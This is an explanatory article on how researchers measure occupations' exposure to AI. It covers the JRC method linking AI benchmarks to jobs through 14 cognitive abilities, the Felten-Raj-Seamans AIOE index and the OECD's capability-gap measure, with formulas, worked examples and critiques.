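# Measuring jobs' exposure to AI by linking benchmarks, cognitive abilities and work tasks

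## Why put cognitive abilities between AI benchmarks and jobs

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) measures how closely what AI does, or what AI researchers work on, matches what an occupation requires. Researchers use it to rank occupations. A high rank does not mean that a job will disappear; the job may just as well change or become better paid. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues published one such ranking in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021). Five of the six authors worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. The team wanted to base the ranking on benchmarks, the standard tests, datasets and competitions that AI researchers use to compare their systems.

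AI benchmarks look very little like work. Typical benchmarks include ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs for testing object recognition), a set of Atari video games, machine translation and RoboCup (a football tournament for robots). Typical work tasks include lifting or moving people, reading e-mails, calculating prices and advising people. Tolan and colleagues found the two too different to match directly, so they linked them through 14 cognitive abilities. These are broad capacities, such as planning or visual processing, that many different tasks require and that a benchmark may also require.

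### What occupations consist of, and who records it

In this framework, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a task is a unit of work activity that produces output. Tolan and colleagues treat each task as an act that transforms an object. The object may be a material thing, as in carrying a heavy load, a piece of information, as in working out a budget, or a relation with other people, as in settling a conflict. They define occupations at the three-digit level of the international classification (ISCO-3), which puts all medical doctors in one group.

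No international source covers every task, so the study combines three. One, the European Working Conditions Survey (EWCS), asks workers, for example, whether their main job involves lifting or moving people, on a seven-point scale from "all of the time" to "never". Another, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), asks how often people read letters, memos or e-mails at work, on a five-point scale from "every day" to "never". These answers vary a good deal between individuals and can be biased.

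O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of what occupations require. Occupational experts compile it from worker surveys, job postings and research, and rate how much each occupation calls for each item. The database is very detailed. The version that *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used to study exposure to language models lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. But O*NET gives only one set of values per occupation, which hides differences between people who share a job title, and it covers only American jobs.

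The JRC method takes 59 tasks from these sources. O*NET classes some of them, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and manual dexterity, as abilities, so the lists of tasks and abilities are less distinct than the definitions suggest.

### Earlier scores: experts, rubrics and patents

In a much-cited 2013 study, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed each occupation as a whole. They labelled some US occupations by their potential for automation and trained a classifier to extend the labels to the rest. They found that 47% of US employment was at high risk, but this result did not hold up well when other researchers looked at differences within occupations. *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2017) compares it with an OECD report that started from the same judgements but applied them to individual workers'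 answers in the PIAAC survey. The share fell to 9%, because people with the same job title do different things and many of them do something that is hard to automate. Tolan and colleagues add that expert predictions capture less of the AI research field than a broad set of benchmarks does. Unlike Frey and Osborne, they do not try to estimate how much labour machines will replace.

In 2018, Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock worked at the level of tasks, scoring them against a rubric of properties that make a task suitable for machine learning. One property is that large digital datasets of inputs and matching outputs exist or could be created. Tolan and colleagues object that a task has this property only once someone is considering it for AI. Such a rubric may therefore partly reflect which tasks developers have already considered, and miss those they haven't.

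Michael Webb's 2020 measure compares AI patents with job tasks. Webb selected the patents by keyword and measured how much their wording overlaps with O*NET's task descriptions, so an occupation scores high if AI patents describe similar tasks. Tolan and colleagues treat this measure as a complement to their own work, which adds a link from particular fields of AI, such as computer vision, to particular abilities.

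These measures are not interchangeable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used the Brynjolfsson and Webb scores and the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans to find work compatible with AI, and noted that each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do.

### The closest relative: the Felten, Raj and Seamans index

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans already had abilities in their method. Their first version, published as *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), covered the effect of AI progress between 2010 and 2015. It used results in fields such as image recognition, tracked by a project of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In the 2017 draft, Felten and colleagues calculated a rate of progress for each field, then linked the fields to 52 items in O*NET. They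 did this with a matrix they called rudimentary, built from their own estimates and those of some computer science doctoral students.

The version that most later studies use is the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE, from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. It drops the rates of progress and starts from ten applications of AI:

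- abstract strategy games and real-time video games
- image recognition, image generation and answering questions about images
- reading comprehension, language modelling and translation
- speech recognition and the recognition of instrumental music

Gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform answered a survey on how each application relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, which range from inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness. Their answers give a relatedness score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. The exposure of an ability is the plain sum over the ten applications:

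$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}$$

An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would get 5.0. The exposure of occupation $k$ is then a weighted average of these sums,

$$\text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

where $L_{jk}$ is O*NET's rating of how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and $I_{jk}$ its rating of how important it is there. As a last step the authors rescale the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

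Without the denominator, surgeons have the third-highest total of all occupations and physicists the fourth. After the division, physicists rank 61st and surgeons drop to 387th, slightly below the average, because surgeons need a wide range of abilities, many of them physical, while physicists rely on a narrower and mostly cognitive set. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to leave open whether AI will replace or assist the people in an exposed occupation.

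*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) recomputed the AIOE with a weight of one on language modelling and zero on the other nine AI applications. Telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top, but across all occupations the new scores correlated with the old at 0.979. A likely reason, found in the 2021 article, is that every application is linked most strongly with cognitive abilities. The AIOE therefore largely ranks occupations by how cognitive they are, and progress in a particular field of AI changes the ranking rather little. The index is still in use, and *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) ranked American occupations with it.

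Tolan and colleagues describe the work of Felten and colleagues as the closest to their own, but their method differs in several ways. They use 328 benchmarks, many more than the Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection contained. They also measure research intensity, the share of AI-related documents that mention a benchmark, instead of the rates of progress used in the 2018 version. Scores on different benchmarks jump at different thresholds, so their slopes are not comparable. Finally, their JRC method describes an occupation by the tasks its workers do and then identifies the abilities those tasks need, whereas Felten and colleagues describe an occupation directly by O*NET's ratings of its abilities.

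### What the ability layer adds

The main argument for putting cognitive abilities between benchmarks and tasks is that one ability serves many tasks. Understanding language helps with reading e-mails, writing them and advising customers. If AI research advances on language, all of these tasks become more exposed, even if no one has built a product for any of them. Using abilities also lets researchers include benchmarks that have no counterpart at work, which a method that matched benchmarks directly to tasks would have to leave out. Tolan and colleagues concede that no work task requires someone to be good at chess, Go or poker, but a program needs memory, learning and planning to play these games well, and some work tasks require the same abilities.

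An occupation's score is a sum over abilities, so it can be broken down by ability. The breakdown shows whether an occupation is exposed through comprehension or through visual processing, and which of its abilities AI research hardly addresses. This is more useful than a rank alone to someone planning training or redesigning a job.

Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, who first presented the framework in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (2020), designed it to work in both directions. Working forwards, one enters current or simulated research activity and estimates its effect on occupations. Working backwards, one starts with an occupation that has little exposure, lists its tasks, finds the abilities those tasks need, and identifies the benchmarks on which research would have to increase before AI affected the occupation much. A funding agency that wanted AI to help with care work, for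 instance, could use this to see where research is missing.

Linking benchmarks to jobs through cognitive abilities assumes that an ability is the same thing in a benchmark as in a job. A Go program's planning is evidence about an office manager's planning only if the capacity carries over, and it may not, since psychologists drew up many of these categories to describe people. Tolan and colleagues note that most of their benchmarks have narrow goals, and that researchers may find it easier to build a specialised system for each. The assumption seems more plausible for large language models, which, as Eloundou and colleagues observe, handle translation, classification and code that used to require separate models. Using abilities also adds a second set of human judgements to the score, because people have to decide which abilities each task and each benchmark needs.

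### Why abilities and not skills

"Ability" and "skill" have similar meanings in everyday speech, and even researchers sometimes interchange them. The 52 items that Felten and colleagues call abilities in 2021 were "skills" in their 2017 draft. Tolan and colleagues define human abilities as innate and primary, and a skill as something a person acquires by combining abilities with experience and knowledge in a particular domain. A skill may not help outside that domain. For example, driving a car is a skill that relies on navigation, among other abilities.

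They also argue that knowledge and experience "are not suitable properties of AI", so linking benchmarks to abilities should produce less measurement error. This was easier to accept in 2021. Language models now hold a great deal of knowledge about law, medicine and most other subjects, and there seems to be little reason not to measure it. Some later work does, such as *Deskilling in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper with O*NET data up to 2025, which measures the AI exposure of abilities, skills and knowledge. The point about domains holds up better, because the layer between benchmarks and tasks has to be made up of capacities that apply across domains.

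### Where the 14 abilities come from

The list first appeared in *AI Extenders* (2019), a paper by Hernández-Orallo and Vold about AI tools that extend human thinking. It combines several existing lists. Two of them, Louis Thurstone's primary mental abilities and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, came from the study of human intelligence. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model places general intelligence at the top, about ten broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. Another source was the table of contents of a book on animal cognition. The rest were the subject areas of a leading AI journal and two proposals for what a test of general AI should cover.

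Tolan and colleagues wanted abilities about as broad as those in the middle level of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but thought some of its categories were too centred on humans and not distinct enough. They matched synonyms, merged related terms and tried to keep the number of abilities manageable. They kept two abilities separate if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. Sensorimotor interaction and visual processing count as separate because blind people handle objects well and a robot could do so with radar. The rule does not require evidence that people or machines actually score differently on the two abilities.

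The three groups in the table, people, ideas and things, are also theirs, and sort the abilities by what each one deals with.

| Group | Ability | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| People | Emotion and self-control | Reading others' emotions; recognising and controlling one's own |
| People | Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe, want and intend, and what they will do |
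| People | Metacognition and confidence assessment | Knowing one's own limits and when to hand a task over |
| People | Communication | Getting the right message to others through a suitable channel |
| Ideas | Comprehension and expression | Understanding, summarising and composing texts, stories and other accounts of ideas |
| Ideas | Planning, sequential decision-making and acting | Foreseeing consequences and choosing a course of action |
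| Ideas | Memory processes | Storing new information for later, in the head or in records |
| Ideas | Attention and search | Picking out what matters from a stream of information |
| Ideas | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples, instructions and demonstrations |
| Ideas | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Drawing new conclusions from numbers, facts and rules |
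| Things | Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving objects and handling them |
| Things | Navigation | Moving oneself or an object safely from place to place |
| Things | Visual processing | Recognising what is in an image or a video |
| Things | Auditory processing | Recognising speech, music, alarms and other sounds |

The authors left musical skill, hand dexterity and driving off the list as too specific. They excluded processing speed, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model includes, because they don't consider it a proper ability, and left out smell and the other minor senses to keep the list short. They also excluded personality traits, although they consider them essential in humans, because a developer can imitate them in a machine by changing its goals.

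The 14 abilities don't include general intelligence or creativity because these would influence all the others. The definitions of the 14 follow similar reasoning. Memory covers only storing new memories, because almost every cognitive task uses short-term memory, and planning leaves out simple decisions, because almost every cognitive system makes them. An ability that every task needed would raise every occupation's score alike, so it could not help to rank them.

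## How the 2021 method computes an exposure score

The exposure score that Tolan and colleagues published in 2021 is a weighted average. For each of the 14 cognitive abilities, they estimate how much of AI research activity concerns it. They then average these 14 figures for each occupation, giving the most weight to the abilities the occupation relies on most.

### From tasks to ability weights

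The calculation starts with the intensity of 59 tasks in 119 ISCO-3 occupations. The intensity $t_i^o$ of task $i$ in occupation $o$ runs from 0 to 1. To get it, the method rescales the survey answers and O\*NET ratings to this range and averages the individual answers within each occupation. Items from different sources that measure similar things agree well, scoring 0.8 to 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency.

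The next step is to decide which abilities each task needs. Six annotators, from a group of researchers in sociology, psychology, computer science and economics, went through every pair of task and ability. They marked a pair only if all instances of the task "inherently" require the ability, whether a robot or a human does the work. Reading a manual, for instance, doesn't require visual processing because a blind person can read one in Braille, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out.

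The annotators followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss the group's results and then answer again. They marked fewer pairs in the second round. Their agreement rose from 80.65% to 87.7%, on a scale where 0% is an even split and 100% is unanimity.

An ability counts as required if at least two of the six annotators marked it. If $\omega_{ij}$ is the number of marks for task $i$ and ability $j$, then

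$$u_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\omega_{ij}\ge 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

All six annotators linked writing letters and e-mails to comprehension and to communication. None linked standing to any ability, so time spent standing has no effect on the score. A link counts only if at least two annotators chose it, which prevents one annotator's unusual choice from creating a link. However, a link that four of the six rejected counts as much as a unanimous one.

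Some kinds of work have many more items in the data than others. Persuading, negotiating and selling account for several of the 59 tasks, with both "Persuasion" and "Persuading or influencing people" on the list. To stop such overlaps from inflating an ability's weight, the authors sort the tasks into 14 task indices, such as strength, accounting and teaching, and average within each. If index $k$ contains $n_k$ tasks, its need for ability $j$ in occupation $o$ is

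$$\phi_{kj}^o=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}u_{ij}\,t_i^o$$

They then add up the indices and divide by the total for all abilities, so that each occupation's weights sum to one:

$$w_j^o=\frac{\sum_k\phi_{kj}^o}{\sum_k\sum_l\phi_{kl}^o}$$

Tolan and colleagues explain the division by comparing a surgeon with someone who classifies offensive images online. The two jobs depend equally on visual processing, but the surgeon also has to handle objects, which AI research addresses much less, so progress in vision alone should affect the surgeon less. Dividing by the total has this effect because the surgeon's other abilities take up part of the weight.

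### From benchmarks to research intensity

For the benchmarks, a group of AI specialists marked which abilities each of the 328 requires, again counting only those that are absolutely necessary. Coverage was very uneven. In their 2020 working paper, Tolan and colleagues divided each benchmark equally among the abilities it requires and added up the shares for each ability. Attention and search received the equivalent of 72.6 benchmarks, comprehension 71.2 and visual processing 67.0, while navigation received 2.1 and metacognition none.

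The authors then weight the benchmarks by research intensity. They searched AITopics, an archive of news, blog posts, conference papers and journal articles kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and counted the documents that mention each benchmark. They converted the counts into shares for each year and averaged these over a chosen period. For the final ranking they used the figures for 2018. If $b_i$ is the intensity of benchmark $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 when the benchmark requires ability $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the research intensity of the ability is

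$$a_j=\frac{\sum_i b_i\,r_{ij}}{\sum_l\sum_i b_i\,r_{il}}$$

The equation printed in the 2021 article lacks the weights $b_i$, as does the one in the short version that Tolan and colleagues published in 2022. Taken literally, it would only count benchmarks, without using the document counts. This is almost certainly a slip, because the 2021 article defines the weights and plots the abilities with them included. The 2020 conference paper by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also multiplies the matrix of benchmarks and abilities by the vector of intensities, and the working paper describes the same multiplication in words. It is less clear whether the final version still divides a benchmark's weight among its abilities. Both 2020 papers do this, but the 2021 article describes only zeros and ones. Without the division, a benchmark that needs five abilities would count five times, once for each.

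The last step multiplies the two sides and sums over the abilities:

$$E_o=\sum_{j=1}^{14}w_j^o\,a_j$$

Since the weights sum to one, $E_o$ is a weighted average of the research intensity of the occupation's abilities, not the share of the work that AI can do. It also doesn't compare the level of an ability that a job requires with the level that AI has reached. For example, adding up a bill and building a statistical model both use quantitative reasoning, so the same $a_j$ applies to both. Some O\*NET ratings reflect how advanced a requirement is, but a higher rating only increases the ability's weight. A job that needs more advanced reasoning can therefore get a higher exposure score, even if the advanced reasoning is harder for AI.

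### A worked example

Suppose there are only three tasks and each forms its own index. An office clerk writes letters with an intensity of 0.8, calculates prices with 0.6 and carries heavy loads with 0.1. For a cleaner, the values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. These numbers and the research intensities below are invented, but the links between tasks and abilities come from Tolan and colleagues. Writing needs comprehension and communication, calculating needs quantitative reasoning, and carrying needs sensorimotor interaction, navigation, and attention and search.

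The clerk's ability needs add up to 2.5, because writing contributes 0.8 to each of two abilities, calculating 0.6 to one, and carrying 0.1 to each of three. The cleaner's add up to 3.0. Dividing each job's ability needs by their total gives the weights.

| Ability | Research intensity | Clerk's weight | Cleaner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and expression | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.033 |
| Communication | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.033 |
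| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.033 |
| Attention and search | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Sensorimotor interaction | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Navigation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| **Exposure score** | | **0.178** | **0.153** |

The clerk scores slightly higher than the cleaner. Most of the cleaner's score comes from attention and search, which contributes 0.09 of the 0.153, but the link between that ability and carrying loads is the weakest in the example. All six annotators agreed that carrying loads needs sensorimotor interaction and navigation, while only two thought it needs attention and search. If the rule required at least three annotators to choose an ability, this link would disappear. The clerk's score would barely change, at 0.173, but the cleaner's would fall to 0.090, about half the clerk's.

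The example also raises a doubt about the reason for dividing by the total. Tolan and colleagues want the score to reflect the extra effort of combining several abilities in one job. But when carrying also requires attention, the cleaner's job needs more abilities and its score goes up. A weighted average falls only when the added ability has a lower research intensity than the rest. Dividing by the total works for the surgeon because little AI research deals with handling objects, but it doesn't represent the general difficulty of doing several things at once.

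### Why count documents instead of scores

The authors count documents instead of using benchmark scores for several reasons. Scores improve in uneven jumps, which makes rates of progress hard to compare. Points in a video game and the quality of a translation have no common unit, whereas document counts use the same unit for every benchmark. Even a single benchmark may have several metrics that improve at different speeds. A high score may also come from a system built for that one test, and nobody knows how to combine it with the system that did well on another. Better results may also come from more data or hardware, or from overfitting to the test.

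Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of research intensity does not indicate progress, since researchers can spend years on a problem without solving it. But they argue that intensity and progress tend to go together, because researchers are drawn to areas where they think a breakthrough has just happened or is close, and write less about problems that are already solved or still too hard. In machine translation and object recognition, for example, intense research led to widely used applications. They also argue that since nobody can predict future progress, the direction of current effort is a sensible guide to the short and medium term. They have to assume, however, that high intensity corresponds to advances that will soon reach real applications.

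This reply is reasonable for problems at the frontier but works badly for problems already solved. If researchers lose interest in a problem once they have solved it, the corresponding ability may lose research intensity just as AI becomes good enough to use at work. The measure is also relative, so an occupation's score can fall while AI is getting better at everything the occupation requires. Between 2008 and 2018, the shares of comprehension, planning and quantitative reasoning fell slightly while those of visual processing and attention rose, although research on all five was growing in absolute terms.

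To check the document counts, the authors repeated the exercise with Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term. The rank correlation between the two sources was 0.43. More than 80% of the benchmarks had search interest at or near zero, and leaving out those with none raised the correlation to 0.68. The authors consider this support for their method. It does show that the AITopics counts don't just reflect quirks of that source, but the higher figure is based on a small part of the list. Both sources also measure attention, so their agreement doesn't show that the counts track progress.

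Some of the counts look odd. Go has by far the highest average intensity, at 0.173. DRIVE, a small collection of retinal photographs, has 0.050, well above the 0.029 for ImageNet, which was central to the rise of deep learning. This is probably because "go" and "drive" are also ordinary English words. The article doesn't explain how the search separated the benchmarks from the everyday words, and Google Trends could easily have the same problem.

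### What the 2020 conference paper did differently

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used the same tasks, abilities and benchmarks a year earlier, but ranked tasks instead of occupations. They converted research intensity into a value for each ability, as above, and then into a value for each task. In their preprint, inductive reasoning ranked first, followed by reading directions or instructions. Arm-hand steadiness ranked last, just below static strength. Persuading, supervising and negotiating were also in the lower half.

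They also ran the calculation backwards, from tasks to benchmarks, and found very little correlation between the benchmarks that work tasks called for and those that researchers were working on. For general office clerks, the model pointed to benchmarks on extracting information, answering questions, understanding narratives and social interaction. They thought the model's main merit was guiding AI research rather than predicting effects on jobs.

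In the conference paper, the strength of a link between a task and an ability was the share of annotators who had marked it, whereas the 2021 article uses the yes-or-no rule. Under the earlier rule, the two marks for attention in the worked example would count as a third of a link and give the cleaner a score of about 0.117, between the two results above. The 2021 article also introduces the averaging into 14 indices, because the authors thought the earlier results depended too much on which tasks happened to have data. It adds the ranking of all 119 occupations, the comparison with wages and the check against Google Trends.

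### The ranking

Tolan and colleagues report each occupation's score as a percentile among the 119 occupations. Electrotechnology engineers come first, followed by database professionals and software developers. Office clerks, doctors and teachers rank well above waiters and cleaners, and street vendors come last. To see how much the annotations affect the ranking, Tolan and colleagues recomputed it with the numbers of marks shifted down and up by one standard deviation.

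| Occupation | Percentile | With fewer marks | With more marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and analysts | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.882 |
| General office clerks | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.664 |
| Locomotive engine drivers | 0.723 | 0.966 | 0.252 |
| Medical doctors | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Primary and early childhood teachers | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| Retail and wholesale managers | 0.370 | 0.193 | 0.857 |
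| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.227 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| Hotel and restaurant managers | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.622 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.244 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.084 |

The authors expected these shifts to have a limited effect on the ranking. The effect is limited for doctors, teachers and cleaners, but locomotive drivers move from near the top to the bottom quarter, and several groups of managers move almost as far in the other direction. The broad contrast between professional and manual work is therefore fairly secure, but the rank of many individual occupations depends on the choices of a few annotators.

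Percentiles also make the occupations look further apart than they are. The working paper by Tolan and colleagues lists scores from an earlier run, scaled so that the highest is 1, and the lowest is 0.77. Office clerks score 0.94, about 20% higher than cleaners at 0.78, although the clerks' percentile places them above almost all other occupations.

Most of the exposure comes through ideas abilities, above all comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation. This is only partly because the group has six abilities and the other two have four each. Even planning, usually the smallest contributor among the ideas abilities, often adds more than communication, the largest among the people abilities. Most occupations rely heavily on people abilities, but AI research hardly addressed them, partly because there were few benchmarks for social interaction. Research on visual processing was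 intense, but the annotators rarely considered it strictly necessary for a task, so it adds almost nothing to any occupation's score. The authors acknowledge that they often marked sensorimotor interaction instead, and that their task data did not yet cover navigation or the processing of unstructured information.

### Wages, and whether AI will replace or assist

Tolan and colleagues compared their percentiles with average wages in 12 EU countries, taken from a 2014 survey of earnings, and found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. Middle-wage occupations show no clear pattern, with high exposure for office clerks and low exposure for fishery workers. Earlier computerisation, according to several studies, mainly automated middle-wage work and pushed people towards low-paid and high-paid jobs. The exposure results should be read with caution because surveys of work tasks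 may leave out abilities that everyone takes for granted, such as moving around a room, following simple instructions or recognising what another person wants. All jobs need these abilities, and they may be hard for AI.

AI could narrow income differences if it replaces well-paid workers in the exposed jobs, or widen them if it makes those workers more productive. The authors think AI will more likely complement workers than replace them, because the applications in question extend human comprehension, attention and conceptualisation. They also draw on the economist David Deming's finding that social and analytic skills complement each other. If AI makes analytic work cheaper, demand for it may rise, and people who combine it with strong social abilities could earn more.

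That argument also requires demand to grow enough to offset the labour saved, and AI to remain weak in abilities for dealing with people. The second condition seemed more likely to hold in 2021, when the method recorded almost no research on social interaction, than it does now that conversational systems are in everyday use. The complementarity is the authors' interpretation and doesn't come from the calculation.

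## How the JRC and the OECD have revised the method

The 2021 ranking used research figures for 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. The JRC has since extended the figures to 2024, using the same 14 abilities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments, has built its own exposure measure. It also links AI to jobs through abilities, but it rates how advanced each ability has to be, which the JRC method does not. Other researchers are trying to measure AI's ability levels with tests instead of expert ratings.

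### The JRC's update to 2024

In June 2025 the JRC presented its method to policymakers in a brief, *Anticipating the impact of AI on occupations* (Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez, 2025). It names engineers, administration professionals (a group that includes policymakers) and teachers among the most affected occupations, and cleaners and construction labourers among the least. This agrees with the 2021 ranking. Dessart and colleagues call the result the "relative impact" of AI, but the score doesn't measure any effect on workers.

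*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (Casas, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2026) updated the method in March 2026. It links 352 benchmarks to 108 tasks and 127 ISCO-3 occupations, and traces exposure in Europe from 2008 to 2024. Three of its six authors had also worked on the 2021 article. The update still weights benchmarks by research intensity. The list of benchmarks has grown by only 24, but the number of tasks has almost doubled from 59. More tasks should make an occupation's score depend less on which activities happen to appear in a survey. They also require more judgement, since the number of possible task-ability pairs has risen from 826 to 1,512.

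Casas and colleagues find that the recent surge of AI research mostly concerns ideas abilities, such as attention and search, comprehension and expression, and logical reasoning. The shares of comprehension and reasoning had fallen slightly between 2008 and 2018, and language models are the likely cause of the reversal. Exposure rose exponentially in all occupational groups because almost every occupation involves some information processing and problem solving, which draw on these abilities. High-skilled occupations remain more exposed than elementary ones, the classification's term for simple, routine jobs such as cleaning.

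A rise in every group at once would be surprising under the 2021 formula. It measures research intensity as each ability's share of AI research, so one ability can gain only if others lose. An occupation that relied equally on all 14 abilities would score 1/14, about 0.071, every year, however much AI research grew. Scores could all rise together if research moved towards abilities that nearly every occupation relies on, as the new findings suggest it has. But no score could exceed the share of the most researched ability, so exponential growth could not last long. The updated score therefore probably reflects the total amount of research as well as its distribution across abilities.

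Suppose the number of documents that mention AI benchmarks grows from 10,000 to 50,000 and each ability keeps its share. Scores based on shares stay the same, while scores based on counts rise fivefold for every occupation and leave the ranking unchanged. The advantage of counts is that an occupation's score no longer falls just because researchers have become even more interested in something else. But a fivefold rise doesn't mean that AI can do five times as much of the job, because the number of documents also grows when a field attracts more researchers, holds more conferences or gets more press coverage. The comparison between occupations is therefore easier to interpret than the size of the increase.

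### The OECD's levels of AI capability

The OECD dropped document counts. In June 2025 it published nine AI Capability Indicators, each a scale with five levels. It developed them over five years with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The OECD's reasons for using abilities resemble the JRC's. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, an economy has tens of thousands of tasks but relatively few basic capabilities, and a single task often needs several capabilities, which AI affects differently.

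Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages in Google Search. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts looked for the highest level that AI reaches reliably, using benchmark results where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, especially for social interaction and creativity, which have few formal tests. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings as of November 2024 and the main weaknesses in AI that explain them.

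| Domain | AI's level | What held AI back in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning; made-up information |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception in language models; poor problem solving in social robots |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models too brittle; other systems limited to narrow fields |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models stay close to existing human knowledge |
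| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Difficulty with unfamiliar information and with judging one's own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning through contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps; working with people |

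Each rating describes the best kind of system in its domain, so no single system has all nine levels. Creativity is rated 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, while language models are typically at level 2. In problem solving, the best systems are symbolic ones, which follow explicit rules and are better than any human at certain narrow tasks, such as planning deliveries. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 in that domain. The ratings could therefore show AI meeting all of an occupation's requirements even though no existing system meets them all. The JRC authors saw the same difficulty with benchmark scores.

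The scales are also not yet consistent with each other. For instance, language models stop making things up at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD acknowledges these problems and calls the indicators a beta version.

The ratings also quickly became outdated. They leave out the agents released since 2025 and most reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The low rating for problem solving is the least likely to describe today's best systems. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but it isn't clear that new ratings were ready in time for the exposure measure published that May.

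### From levels to a capability gap

The OECD's AI Exposure Measure (2026) compares AI's capability levels with those that occupations require. The smaller this capability gap, the higher an occupation's exposure. The measure is meant to help assess effects over the next five to ten years, but the gap depends on what AI can do now. Looking ahead therefore requires assuming higher levels for AI and recalculating the gap.

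To find the required levels, the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* set out a plan in 2025. Job experts would first judge the levels for a representative sample of occupations and tasks. AI-based techniques and statistical inference would then extend these judgements to the rest of O\*NET, which in the OECD's count describes about 900 occupations, and to its European counterpart. With levels on both sides, the simplest way to compute a gap is

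$$G_o=\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max(0,\;r_{od}-a_d)$$

where $r_{od}$ is the level that occupation $o$ requires in domain $d$ and $a_d$ is AI's level. The maximum ensures that a surplus in one domain can't make up for a shortfall in another. AI's strong language abilities, for example, would not reduce a firefighter's gap in manipulation. The published index may differ in its details, but it too covers nine domains and falls to zero when AI matches everything a job requires.

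The OECD illustrated the required levels with the teaching task of adapting methods and materials to students' different needs and interests. Teachers need level 5 language to explain things clearly to students with different backgrounds, and level 5 social interaction to build rapport and respond to emotions. They need level 4 problem solving to work out why a student or a group doesn't understand. Comparing these levels with the 2024 ratings gives the following gaps.

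| Domain | Level the task requires | AI's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

If AI rose to level 3 in problem solving, the total would fall to 6. A clerical task that needed level 3 language and level 2 in the other two domains would have no gap, and further progress in AI would not change its score.

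*OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, an article in Wealth Professional, a trade magazine for financial advisers, reports figures from the finished measure. Office and administrative support has the smallest average gap of all major groups, at 0.8. Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Production occupations (2.0), food preparation and serving (2.5) and sales (2.6) have the next smallest average gaps. Legal occupations and education both have a gap of 5.8, and community and social services have the largest, at 6.4. Chief executives, judges, psychiatrists and firefighters are among the least exposed individual occupations.

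The 5.8 for education covers all nine domains, while the teaching task above reached 7 in only three. Adapting lessons to each student is probably one of the harder things teachers do, so the levels for teaching as a whole are presumably lower. The OECD also called its levels for this task tentative.

With only five levels, a single expert decision can affect many scores. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 and settled on 3. Had they chosen 2, the formula above would add a full point to the gap of every occupation that needs level 3 language or higher. That is a large change for office work, where the average gap is 0.8. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences.

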